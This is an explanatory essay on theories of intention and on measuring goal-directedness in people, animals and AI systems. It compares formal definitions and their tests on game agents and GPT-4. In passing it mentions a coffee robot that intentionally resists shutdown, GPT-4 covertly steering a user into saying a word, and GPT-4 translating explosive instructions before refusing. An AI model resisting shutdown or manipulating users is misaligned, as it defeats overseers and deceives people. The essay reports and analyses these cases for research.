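The stumble is modeled on a famous case of Davidson's. A climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he never chose to let go. Davidson's theory explains intentional action as caused by such wants and beliefs, and he doubted that anyone could spell out what the climber's case lacks.

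Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The chain can also go wrong after a genuine action. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but it would be odd to say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes several responses, including Alfred Mele's requirement that forming an intention be the *proximate* cause of the action, with nothing relevant in between. The climber's case fails this condition because his attack of nerves comes in between. But in every ordinary action, signals in the brain and muscles also come between intention and movement, so Mele needs to explain why they don't disqualify the action.

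Other philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, require the movement to be sensitive to what the agent needs to do. A climber who lets go on purpose would release his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed a latch fastening it to his hips. This proposal is the most useful for an observer because it suggests a test. On the rougher floor, Oscar's deliberate push would rise to 8, while his stumble would presumably stay the same. It's harder to decide what kind of sensitivity is enough. If a climber's hands happened to shake harder on a stickier rope, his movement would also be sensitive to the rope, but he would still have dropped his companion by accident.

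Harry Frankfurt looked at what happens during an action instead of before it. He held that the agent must guide the movement while making it, and nothing guides the climber's fingers. But if guidance is a causal process, a fluke could presumably occur within it too. Guidance also doesn't deal with the case of the pigs, since nobody guides a bullet after firing it. For such cases, Mele and Paul Moser require the result to come about roughly as the agent planned. That excludes the stampede, but "roughly" is vague. Oscar still put the box at 100 centimetres intentionally if it glanced off a crate on the way, but not if it stopped short and the neighbour's dog dragged it the rest of the way, and many cases fall between these two.

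In *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, Chen (2025) considers whether the representations that control the details of a movement could solve this problem.

The four-part account has the same problem. It requires an intentional agent to act because of its prediction, and the climber's prediction did cause his hands to open. The account can exclude the climber by requiring the agent to select the action, since he selected nothing. It needs something more to exclude the marksman, who did select his shot.

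### Anscombe's question

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had taken a different approach in her book *Intention* (1957). Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, describes the book as an account of what it is to do something on purpose, and says that readers often miss its underlying structure. Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?" applies to what someone is doing, where the question asks for a reason for acting. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, but "I didn't realise I was doing that" rejects the question. The climber has to reject it too, since he can explain what made his hands open but not what he opened them *for*.

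In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping poisoned water into the cistern of a house. Asked why at each step, he would answer that he is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. These all describe a single action, which is intentional under each description. He is also making the pump click, and if he hasn't noticed, the action is not intentional under that description. We therefore need to specify a description when we ask whether an action was intentional. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, notes that these answers reverse the order of the man's reasoning, which began with the people he wanted to poison and worked back to moving his arm.

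Now suppose somebody hired him only to pump, and he carries on after discovering the poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. So people can do something "intentionally" without intending it. Lawyers similarly distinguish direct intent, which covers what the agent wants to bring about, from indirect intent, which also covers almost certain side effects. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money directly intends to destroy the plane and indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. The four-part account concerns direct intent.

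Anscombe denied that an intention is a cause of the action, so she had no need to separate good causal chains from deviant ones. But her test works best on someone who can and will answer honestly. For a cat, a machine or a liar, the observer needs a test that doesn't depend on what the agent says.

### Two bombers

Michael Bratman described two pilots who want to weaken an enemy by dropping bombs and who predict the same deaths. He was developing earlier wartime cases from Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett (The Information Philosopher, *Double Effect*). Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, kill the children in it and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. Bratman holds that Terror Bomber intends the deaths and Strategic Bomber only foresees them. Many people think this difference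 matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*).

For Bratman, the pilots differ in what their plans commit them to. Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be at school. If moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has a reason to leave the troops where they are. Strategic Bomber has no such reason, and if the children left, he would bomb the plant anyway.

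The legal philosopher Antony Duff offers a shorter test, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes. An agent intends the effects whose absence would make the action a failure in the agent's own eyes. If the plant burned and every child escaped, Strategic Bomber would consider the mission a success, but Terror Bomber would consider it a failure.

In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the story leaves out too much of the pilots' psychology. If both pilots have the same beliefs about what will weaken the enemy, it is unclear why one of them sets out to kill children. Spelling out these beliefs makes the objection stronger.

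### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

No formal definition of intention is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the search for one "the road to hell". In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that thing.

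They represent the situation as a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on its causes. The agent has probabilities for what might happen and a utility for each possible outcome. Let $a$ be the action it takes and $\text{REF}(a)$ a set of alternatives to compare with $a$. The agent intends to affect a variable if that variable belongs to some set $O$ for which

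$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in \text{REF}(a)} EU(a' \text{, with } O \text{ as it would be under } a)$$

and no smaller part of $O$ would do. $EU$ stands for expected utility. In other words, if the variables in $O$ were going to turn out as they would under $a$ anyway, some alternative would be at least as good.

Suppose Oscar values having his table against the wall at 10, the effort of pushing it at −2, and waking the neighbour at −1. Pushing the table then has a total value of 7, and his only alternative is to stay in his chair.

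| What would happen anyway | Value of staying | Value of pushing | Is staying at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 | No |
| Neighbour wakes | −1 | 7 | No |
| Table reaches the wall | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Both | 9 | 7 | Yes |

Oscar intends to affect the table's position. The last row would also include the neighbour, but the table's position is enough by itself, so the set containing both is not minimal.

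The definition uses sets because agents can have several reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Each death is worth 50 to him, and prison is worth −200. If he has a 20% chance of prison, planting the bomb is worth $50 + 50 - 40 = 60$. If either Rufus or Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. Testing one death at a time would therefore lead us to conclude that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, and he would not plant it. The smallest set of outcomes that would change his decision if guaranteed contains both deaths, so he intends both.

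What an agent intends also depends on the alternatives considered. Daniel can fund one programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or another that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He picks the first, which is worth $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics, because he would still fund the programme if either group alone were guaranteed support without it. If the second programme is also an alternative, guaranteeing support for the 5 schools would make that programme worth $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$, so he would switch to it. Guaranteeing the schools is then enough to change his choice, so he intends to support only the schools.

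Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by letting the observer choose the reference set, which usually contains only the option of doing nothing and sometimes also the morally best option. This freedom need not be a problem, since the two results can both be right as answers to different questions. Daniel funded the first programme, rather than nothing, for the sake of both schools and clinics, but he chose it over the second for the sake of schools alone. Anscombe's question "Why?" is ambiguous in the same way until someone specifies the alternative.

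They have less success with the climber. They count an action as intended if the agent had at least two options and none had higher expected utility than the one it took. They argue that by the time the climber let go, he had no alternative, so he did not intend to let go. That verdict is right, but whoever builds the model must already know that he had lost control. If the model includes holding on as an option, and letting go is better for him, the slip counts as intended, because the definition assumes that an agent who takes the best action takes it for that reason.

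### Ward and colleagues' definition

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed this approach further in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which asks whether a guaranteed outcome would remove the reason for the action. The main change is that they guarantee particular outcomes in particular circumstances, where Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold a whole variable fixed. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative, $Y$ a set of variables and $W$ the circumstances in which their outcomes are guaranteed. The agent intentionally causes those outcomes if

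$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U \text{, with } Y \text{ as under } \pi \text{ in the circumstances } W]$$

and neither $Y$ nor $W$ could be any smaller. In one example, a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance. The spy welcomes this but didn't intentionally cause it.

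Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own view of the world, its decision is a cause of that outcome. They also prove that the outcome must lie on a path from the decision $D$ to something the agent values, $U$:

$$D \to O \to U$$

Side effects are not intended because they don't contribute to anything the agent wants, whereas means are intended because they do. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. The fire leads to the payment he wants, but the loss of the car contributes nothing to it. To fetch coffee, a robot intentionally gets the beans, works the machine and, if it has to, resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is delivered.

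The result for each bomber is the one Bratman wanted. Suppose that weakening the enemy is worth 100 to each pilot and the flight itself is worth −10, and ignore any value they place on the children's lives. Bombing is then worth 90, and staying at the airfield is worth nothing. Terror Bomber expects the deaths to cause terror and the terror to weaken the enemy. If the children were going to die anyway, he could stay at the airfield and get 100, so he intends their deaths. Strategic Bomber expects only the loss of the plant to weaken the enemy. If the children were going to die anyway, staying would still be worth nothing, so he doesn't intend their deaths. He does intend the plant's destruction, because he would stay if the plant were going to blow up by itself.

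Di Nucci suggests giving both pilots the same beliefs. Each thinks that either the deaths or the loss of the plant would be enough to weaken the enemy. If the children were going to die anyway, both could stay at the airfield, so both intend the deaths. On this definition, two pilots with the same beliefs, values and policy can't have different intentions. On Bratman's account they can, because one pilot may have settled on a plan that depends on the plant and the other on a plan that depends on the school. Ward and colleagues think their definition captures commitment because it applies to a whole policy rather than a single act. But even if the pilots' policies would differ if the school moved to another town, the pilots have the same intentions under the definition while the school is next to the plant.

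A further difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness, is how finely to divide the results. In a variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first give the model separate variables for hitting the man and for his death. Since it is the collision that stops the trolley, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends to kill him. They suggest using one variable if the person can't imagine hitting him without killing him.

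The same problem arises in logic. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that someone can intend one thing without intending another, even if they know the two are equivalent. If so, the observer has to find out how the agent itself distinguishes the results, which is again Anscombe's point about descriptions.

### Trying the definition on machines

An observer can't usually inspect an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every possible intervention and departs from its original policy only for a strict gain. They acknowledge that the behavioural version is very permissive for other systems. For example, a thermostat leaves the heating off if somebody else keeps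 the room at 20 degrees, so by this test it intended the room to be warm.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to programs that earlier researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program had trained with coins in many places, and it stopped heading for the end when a coin lay in front of it. They conclude that this second program intended to get the coin. This conclusion is less convincing than the first, because a program that had merely learned to run towards coins would also pass, just as Hershberger's chicks ran towards their food. The full definition also requires checking every combination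 of outcomes, which they admit is infeasible.

Their other subject was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Both GPT-4 and the CoinRun programs, which date from about 2022, are now old. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get help. In another conversation, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and it kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then changed its hints.

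In one conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By the behavioural test, this change in behaviour meant that GPT-4 had intended the user to know how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

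On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes more generally that changing a prompt may alter what a language model believes or start it playing a role, and that an experimenter can't easily tell which. The same doubt applies to the successful conversations, since aspirin may simply be the usual next piece of advice once an ambulance is coming. These conversations are also single examples, with no count of how often GPT-4 behaved this way. In the banana game, the experimenters supplied the goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that behaviour which a prompt or training already explains is not independent evidence of an objective intrinsic to the model.

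Researchers still use the definition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) built benchmarks from it and concluded that language models can have consistent intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies it to the design of an algorithm, counting an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was structured in order to produce it. This test seems better at identifying the designer's intentions than the algorithm's.

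### Means, side effects and unlikely successes

The two definitions usually agree. Both exclude side effects and include means, though they can include a means and leave out the end it serves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who assigns a value of 10 to good grades, 10 to the job they would bring, and -1 to studying. Studying is worth 19 in total. If she were going to get the grades anyway, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. If she were going to get only the job anyway, not studying would be worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying the better choice, so the minimal set of intended outcomes contains only the grades. By this definition she doesn't intend to get the job, although she wants it just as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can make the job count as intended by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. Ward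 and colleagues also require the set to be minimal, so their definition needs the same change.

The definitions diverge when success is uncertain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the best outcome the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have no influence over that outcome, as when the recommender's user falls asleep with the app running. The rule also excludes good results that fall short of the best. Suppose surgery has a 10% chance of curing a patient, a 30% chance of giving her ten more years, and a 60% chance of killing her, and that she will soon die without it. The surgeon values the cure at 10, the ten years at 8 and death at 0, and operating costs 1.2. Surgery is then worth

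$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 - 1.2 = 2.2$$

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the surgeon intends the cure but not the ten years. They recognise the difficulty and suggest that when success is unlikely, we should speak of what an agent *hopes* for, which may include any reasonably good result. For example, we would not say that a person buying a lottery ticket intends to win.

Ward and colleagues' definition can give the opposite answer. If the patient were going to get the ten years anyway in the circumstances where surgery would provide them, not operating would be worth 2.4, which is enough to remove the reason for surgery. If the cure were guaranteed in the same way, not operating would be worth only 1. So the surgeon intends the ten years but not the cure. This answer depends on treating each result as a single circumstance, but the surgeon's intention shouldn't depend on how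 finely the model divides up chance. If the model has a hundred equally likely circumstances instead, guaranteeing the cure in all ten cases where surgery would provide it, and the ten years in fifteen of the thirty where surgery would provide them, makes not operating worth exactly 2.2. That is just enough to remove the reason for surgery, so the cure counts as intended again.

A goal region handles this case better. The region contains the cure and the ten years. Surgery has a 40% chance of reaching it, and doing nothing has no chance. The surgeon intends either of these outcomes but not the death. The observer still needs utilities to tell whether the surgeon prefers the cure to the ten years and whether the operation is worth the risk.

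Regions can deal with side effects too, provided the observer doesn't infer the goal from the result. A property that the region leaves unrestricted is not part of the goal. Oscar's table ends up 2 centimetres from the wall with the neighbour awake, but his goal region includes every position from 0 to 5 centimetres whether or not the neighbour is awake, so waking the neighbour is not part of his goal.

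The goal region alone doesn't show which means an agent intends. Terror Bomber's goal region is the set of states in which the enemy is weaker, and it places no restriction on what happens to the children. By that test, their deaths are a side effect for him, just as they are for Strategic Bomber. But only Terror Bomber expects to weaken the enemy through those deaths. The account therefore has to record the steps in the agent's prediction as well as its end point, and count a step as intended if the agent relies on it to reach the region.

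| Result | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ward and colleagues | Goal region with predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar wakes the neighbour | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Terror Bomber kills the children | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| The patient dies in surgery | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Surgery cures her | Intended | Not intended, with three circumstances | Intended |
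| Surgery gives her ten years | Not intended | Intended | Intended |

Recording the steps an agent expects also helps with the marksman case. The marksman expected a bullet to kill his enemy and didn't predict the pigs' part in the death. He intended the death, but it didn't happen by the steps he relied on, so he didn't kill his enemy intentionally. This requirement restates Mele and Moser's condition, and the observer still has to judge how far events can depart from the prediction before success becomes an accident.

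## Whether the goals are in the system or in our description

We can predict Oscar's pushes by assuming that he wants the box between 90 and 110 centimetres and that he knows the floor. We can also predict when a thermostat will turn on the heating by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Instrumentalists would therefore attribute goals to both, whereas realists would first ask whether anything inside them functions as a goal.

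### The intentional stance and real patterns

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed, and so expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. If somebody throws a brick at a person, an observer taking the intentional stance can predict that the person will duck. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve.

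This can make beliefs and desires look like useful fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that the stance picks out patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the item-by-item record. His simplest example is a grid of 900 dots that form five black bars. Recording every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Naming one dot takes about 10 bits, so nine stray dots add only about 90. Even if a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 730 bits plus a few for the bars, so the pattern is faint but real. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars no longer saves any bits.

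Oscar's pushes have a pattern in this sense, because the description "he pushes so that the box stops at the target", together with the event mapping, can replace a table of 10,000 entries for different loads and targets.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. Some patterns of cells move across the grid, and a big enough arrangement of these patterns could work as a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps. Asking what a good chess player would do is far quicker, but the prediction might be wrong. Nothing on the grid is hidden, so if this chess player has goals, they are patterns in the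 cells.

Dennett called his view "mild realism", but stronger realists reject one of its consequences. Suppose Brown and Jones have theories of what Ella believes and wants that mostly agree, but Brown sometimes expects her to order the lobster when Jones expects the steak. If both theories predict well over the years, and neither man can improve his by studying its mistakes, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of Ella's mind. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the difference, because Brown and Jones sometimes predict different actions.

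### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that behaviour doesn't settle such questions. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour, and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The judge could not distinguish the machine from an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

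The example works for goals too. Suppose the machine's remarks in every conversation steer the judge towards opening a window. An observer taking the intentional stance would predict those remarks very well by supposing that the machine wanted the window open. But the machine doesn't choose any remark for its predicted effect on the judge; the programmers did that when they wrote the conversations.

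Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 10 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 100 turns, the machine would need $10^{100}$ conversations, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block accepted this, but he needed only a conceivable machine to argue against the view that intelligence *consists of* a capacity for certain behaviour. Behaviour is still good evidence of intelligence on his argument, since anything that actually talks like this for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers.

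The reply from size is weaker for simpler tasks, because an ordinary computer could store 10,000 pushes. The list also passes Dennett's test, since its entries compress into one line. So the pattern in the machine's behaviour is real, but the machine doesn't use it to choose a push. Dennett can say that this makes no difference to a forecaster, but it matters to the four-part account, which requires the agent to choose *because of* its prediction.

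### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by a goal it pursues. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions under consideration, and $M_g$ the probability averaged over all the goals. If the observer starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

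$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

For example, suppose Oscar can push with a strength of 4, 6 or 8. The observer thinks that if Oscar has a goal, it is equally likely to be 60 or 100 centimetres. The observer sees three pushes on each floor. Oscar always uses 6 on the smooth floor and 8 on the rougher one, so the box stops at 100 centimetres every time.

If Oscar is a device, the observer has to learn a separate rule for each floor. The first push has a probability of 1/3, and each repetition makes the next one more likely, so the three pushes on one floor have a probability of $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{4} \times \frac{3}{5} = \frac{1}{10}$. For both floors, $M_d$ is 0.01. If Oscar is an agent who wants the box at 100 and makes mistakes at an unknown rate, all six pushes have a probability of 1/7. They are very unlikely if he wants the other target, so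 $M_g$ is about half of 1/7, or 0.073.

| Pushes observed | $M_d$ | $M_g$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on the smooth floor, 8 on the rougher one | 0.01 | 0.073 | 88% |
| 6 on both floors | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 8% |

The method correctly separates Oscar from a machine that always pushes with 6. But a machine that measures the friction $c$ and pushes with $c + 5$ would also get 88%, and after ten pushes on each floor it would get 99%. More evidence of the same kind makes the observer more confident without showing how the machine works. The result also depends on the starting assumption, and an observer who at first thought agents were only 10% likely would give Oscar 45% after six pushes.

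Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions were four goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions were rules that choose a move from the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle, and there are more than $10^{14}$ of these even without allowing for errors. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability of its behaviour was 18.16 under the device descriptions and 11.31 under the agent descriptions. The behaviour was therefore $e^{6.85} \approx 944$ times as likely under the agent descriptions, which gives a 99.9% probability that the triangle is an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when it needed only 36, still counted as an agent, while one that ran in circles counted as a device.

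A triangle that moved at random was rated 92% likely to be a device, although neither kind of description predicted its movement well. The percentage compares two explanations and doesn't measure how good either one is. It also depends on which descriptions are on the lists. If the devices included every possible computer program, some of those programs would themselves pursue goals, and the penalty for describing an agent as a device could never exceed a fixed amount.

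Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer is relative to an observer. They would say that even the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its numerical weights. Comparing lengths is a sensible way to measure how convenient a description is, but it doesn't show whether the program predicts anything.

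### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, replaces the choice between two kinds of system with a score. The observer proposes a utility function $U$ and asks how much better it predicts a policy $\pi$ than random guessing would. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, the observer considers every average level of utility that a policy could achieve. For each level, the observer takes the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible otherwise. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of these policies, the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of $\pi$ is

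$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D} \right) \right]$$

where $D$ is a decision, $o_D$ is what the agent observes before making it, and $n_D$ is the number of options.

For example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model in $\Pi_U$ also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, against $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that changing the sign of the score would distinguish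 the two.

The score is zero if the agent can't affect the utility, and multiplying the utility function by 2 doesn't change the score. The score also tends to fall when success becomes easier, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. In a grid where an agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 16.8 when it was three squares long, though the score rose slightly to 18.9 for four.

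When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that predicted best, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described it better than the one it was optimal for. The gap was much larger for an agent that moved at random one time in ten. It scored 2.4 for the reward its designers had used to build its policy, and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can therefore differ from the goal that produced it.

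The observer's choice of variables also affects the score. If the utility can depend on the agent's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because the goal of doing exactly what it does predicts its behavior perfectly. If the observer doesn't record the cheese, the mouse may score too low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence a set of variables provides, and a low score as a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals.

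### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency requires such choices. They start from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer must make an independent choice to apply each condition, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

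An observer has to decide where the agent ends. If a person explores a dark room with a stick, the boundary could be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network or just the last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that these are simply different systems and that different things are true of them. They reply that their case also rests on the other three conditions.

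They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. They rely on Kenton and colleagues' causal method for finding agents, and its results depend on which variables the observer includes. This dependence seems to reflect the limits of the observer's information rather than a free choice. An observer who left out the cheese and then learned about it would have a reason to correct the description.

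The third condition is the most important here, because an observer can attribute a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness in prediction, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary. But the principles people propose agree about the worst cases. The zero reward gets a MEG score of zero for every system, and attributing a goal to the rock doesn't help anyone predict where it will roll.

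Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change, as with the machine that pushes with $c + 5$. Two observers who agree on everything the machine does could still disagree about whether it is adaptive, until they say which kind of change they mean.

A property can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. In physics, a seated passenger is at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both answers are correct, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one into the other. Abel and colleagues can't yet offer a comparable conversion, because they acknowledge that they have no precise definition of a frame and no formal proof of their claim. They also claim only that the source of action differs between two plausible frames in some cases, so some systems may satisfy the condition in every plausible frame.

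### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their objections concern goals that an agent can't achieve. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it is indistinguishable from one wandering. They infer that the measure counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. This seems backwards, because the score in such cases is zero, which means no evidence of a goal. The real difficulty is that a hungry mouse searching an empty maze also scores zero, although it has a goal. An experimenter could address this by testing the mouse again with cheese in the maze.

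Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that other agents complicate the calculation. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it. That mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, what each expects the other to expect, and so on, and the calculation soon becomes too large. They are right that this makes measurement impractical in many realistic settings, but they concede that the absence of a measurement isn't evidence that there is nothing to measure.

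Identifying a goal by looking inside the agent is also difficult, because different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a goal may depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that learns to search a maze for cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow, so examining its brain would not reveal "cheese" as the goal. A realist can accept this and say that the goal in the mouse is something yellow, which in this maze happens to be cheese. An experimenter could test this claim by checking whether the mouse also searches for a yellow block of wax.

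To show how hard it is to find goals inside a system, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the result supports a much weaker claim. If the two tasks require different answers, anyone could tell the networks apart by running them on a few test examples, so the weights must contain the information and the classifiers failed to extract it. The networks also didn't act on anything, so it is doubtful that they had goals of the relevant kind.

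### The realist reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, describes something real only if the brain contains structures that match it. On this view, the behaviour we see comes from a neat inner process partly hidden by noise. Dennett replied that a neat pattern can come from an untidy process. He printed some of his black bars by drawing exact bars and adding stray dots. He made others by starting with blurred clusters and repeatedly giving neighbouring dots the colour of the majority. The two kinds look much alike, and Dennett thinks it can be rational to describe both as bars and ignore how they arose.

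The reply shows that orderly behaviour doesn't prove there is an orderly mechanism. But Dennett notes that the edges of the second kind of bar are more often slightly out of place, so a careful observer can tell the two apart. We can ignore this difference if we only want to predict the next dot, but not if we want to know how the bars came about.

Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that realists have a problem instrumentalists don't, because finding a representation of a goal inside a system doesn't show how that goal relates to the system's others. Instrumentalists attribute goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour, and there is no pattern without some coherence. Suppose one part of a robot represents the goal of having a box at 100 centimetres and pushes it there, while another part represents the goal of having it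 at 40 and drags it back. Each part chooses its action because of an accurate prediction, but the robot as a whole keeps undoing its own work.

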